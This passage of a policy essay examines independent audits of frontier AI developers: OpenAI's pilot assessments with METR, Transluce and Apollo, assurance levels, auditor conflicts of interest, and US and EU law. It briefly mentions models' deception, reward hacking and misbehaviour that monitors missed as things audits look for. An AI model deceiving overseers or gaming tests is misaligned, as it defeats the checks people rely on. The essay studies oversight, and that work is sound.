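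| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what existing monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect faults such as deception and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

OpenAI will give Transluce much more access than outsiders usually get. Transluce's staff will read unpublished tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more, and will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

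Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, the public would not know.

Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research also can't publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told an assessor that her manager signs every request without opening it, and the assessor couldn't see which files the manager had opened, OpenAI would have to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself before the assessor could publish the claim.

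Staff may also be slow to volunteer such things. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Those messages might well show whether people discuss the evidence before they approve a run or just ask for a quick signature.

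OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But by 4 December, Apollo Research considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

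Mowshowitz seems right that people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and say clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the access is growing.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both be called independent yet justify very different levels of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

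| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
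| AAL-4 | The same, and the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Not yet feasible |

In the invented audit, an auditor who reads only the approval policy and the 40 signed approvals is relying on what the company chose to show her. She relies on that much less if she also has the cluster's records and private interviews. To rule out deception, she would have to know that no other cluster exists, that nobody altered the records, and that the engineer who demonstrated the launch software used the real version.

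METR's work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in its scope and access to private data. But it relied on figures that Anthropic produced and covered only one risk, so it was not a full AAL-2 audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which those conclusions hold. For a finding that a gate is real, the conditions might be that the launch software and the list of approvers stay the same. A change to either would trigger a new check, rather than waiting for the next annual audit.

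### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. Refusing a fee only partly solves this, because an organisation that studies AI companies also needs access to them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as other companies that have given it access and model use. It might lose its next invitation if it wrote a harsh report. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the extent of the redactions, which is some evidence against undue influence. But the most important influence would be on what an auditor decides not to pursue, and readers can't see that.

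Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour. But an auditor has a conflict of interest if its client might one day buy it, even if everyone involved behaves well.

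A company's choice of auditor can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. If five firms each independently had a 60% chance of noticing that the company's launch software doesn't wait for approval, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would miss the fault. A company that could get a first impression from all five before hiring could then pick the most favourable. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also require disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

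They also want a body that checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It might send a second team to repeat a few audits, which would help with careless auditors as well as compromised ones.

The proposal's authors have interests too. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all get work from more auditing, and Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, and people who have done such assessments are the most likely to know what goes wrong with them.

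Technology can reduce one way a developer might influence an evaluation. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which, according to the company, Google cannot see the evaluator's test questions. This keeps the developer from preparing a model for those questions, although it could still decide which model to submit.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now affect how companies develop the most capable models. They mostly require a company to publish its plans, report failures or admit an auditor, which is different from requiring a person to approve a step.

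California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

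So the law does cover a company's internal checks, but it lets the company decide who reviews the risks and what result would stop the work. If a company wrote "our research director must approve every large training run" into its framework, it would be legally bound by that sentence and face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it. Writing a less specific framework would leave it with fewer commitments to break. Even the maximum penalty is small by industry standards, at half the cost of two idle days in the hypothetical $100 million training run.

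SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports can reveal that a gate failed, but only after a serious incident. If an engineer approves a loosened data filter in 50 seconds, that alone is not a reportable incident.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring companies to publish a framework and report incidents, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

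Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains that, from 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit can establish whether a company kept its commitments, but the auditor would have little to test if the company had committed only to "appropriate review".

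The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a model that exists only inside a company.

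The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, comes closest to a gate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, but Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. They also have to assign responsibility for managing those risks and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the code doesn't require a named person to sign off before each large training run.

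Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. For example, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants must be able to disregard its ranking. The article does not cover decisions made during development, such as who should approve the dataset or the training run that produced the software.

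A law can require a named person's approval, as EU law does for each batch of medicine, but AI regulators don't yet have an agreed specification for judging a new model.

### How much governments can see

Toner and colleagues found at a closed workshop in July 2025 that outsiders' knowledge of automated research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some transparency laws had passed by the time their report came out in January 2026, but these did not focus on signs of how far automation had gone. The participants worried that research could accelerate sharply in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the companies. They also expected that a wider gap between internal and public models would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

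Companies have released far better information since then, including Anthropic's automation index, OpenAI's measurements of agents' work and METR's study, but disclosure is still voluntary. California receives summaries of risk assessments, but the summaries don't have to include how much work agents lead or how many training runs a person refused.

More data might not settle the argument about where automated AI research is heading. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so both sides may see support in the same data. Workshop participants still favoured collecting more. A regulator can check whether a training run was approved without first deciding which side is right.

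### For and against a mandate

Mandatory disclosure could spread the information that Anthropic redacted, and a government database of training methods would attract spies. Confidential audits reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Finding expert staff is another constraint. At METR's pace, studying ten companies every quarter would take about 21 full-time staff. That is a small number for an industry of this size, but they would need skills that the companies themselves pay very well for.

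Legislation is also slow. Illinois's audits begin almost eighteen months after the governor signed the bill, while the jump in automation at Anthropic took about six months, from February to August. A statute that listed the steps a person must approve might soon list the wrong ones. Worse, it could require hundreds of extra signatures that nobody has time to think about. Brundage and colleagues want much more auditing, but they list its decline into a "checkbox exercise" among the main dangers.

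Voluntary checks, however, have only a short record. Within about two months, Altman's promise of employee-like access became a set of pilots that one of the assessors considers too narrow. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. A company under pressure can withdraw voluntary access more easily than it can break a law, and a company that lets auditors in takes on burdens that a more secretive rival avoids. Amodei's proposed legislation would address this by placing evaluators inside every leading lab.

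Congress could already take the narrower step of subpoenaing Anthropic, which wouldn't require a new law. Mowshowitz endorses this suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper and says legislators should want to see the full METR report. A subpoena could give Congress the redacted material once, but it wouldn't provide regular access or information about other companies.

The case for legally requiring companies to admit auditors is stronger than the case for requiring a long list of approvals. Auditors can follow a company's work as it changes and check whether the approvals it already claims are real. It could still be worth legally requiring a named person to approve a very few steps, such as the first internal use of a much stronger model, because these decisions are rare enough that a team has time to take them seriously. The law would have to let an auditor test that work stops without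 the signature, because otherwise a company could comply by adding a name to a form.
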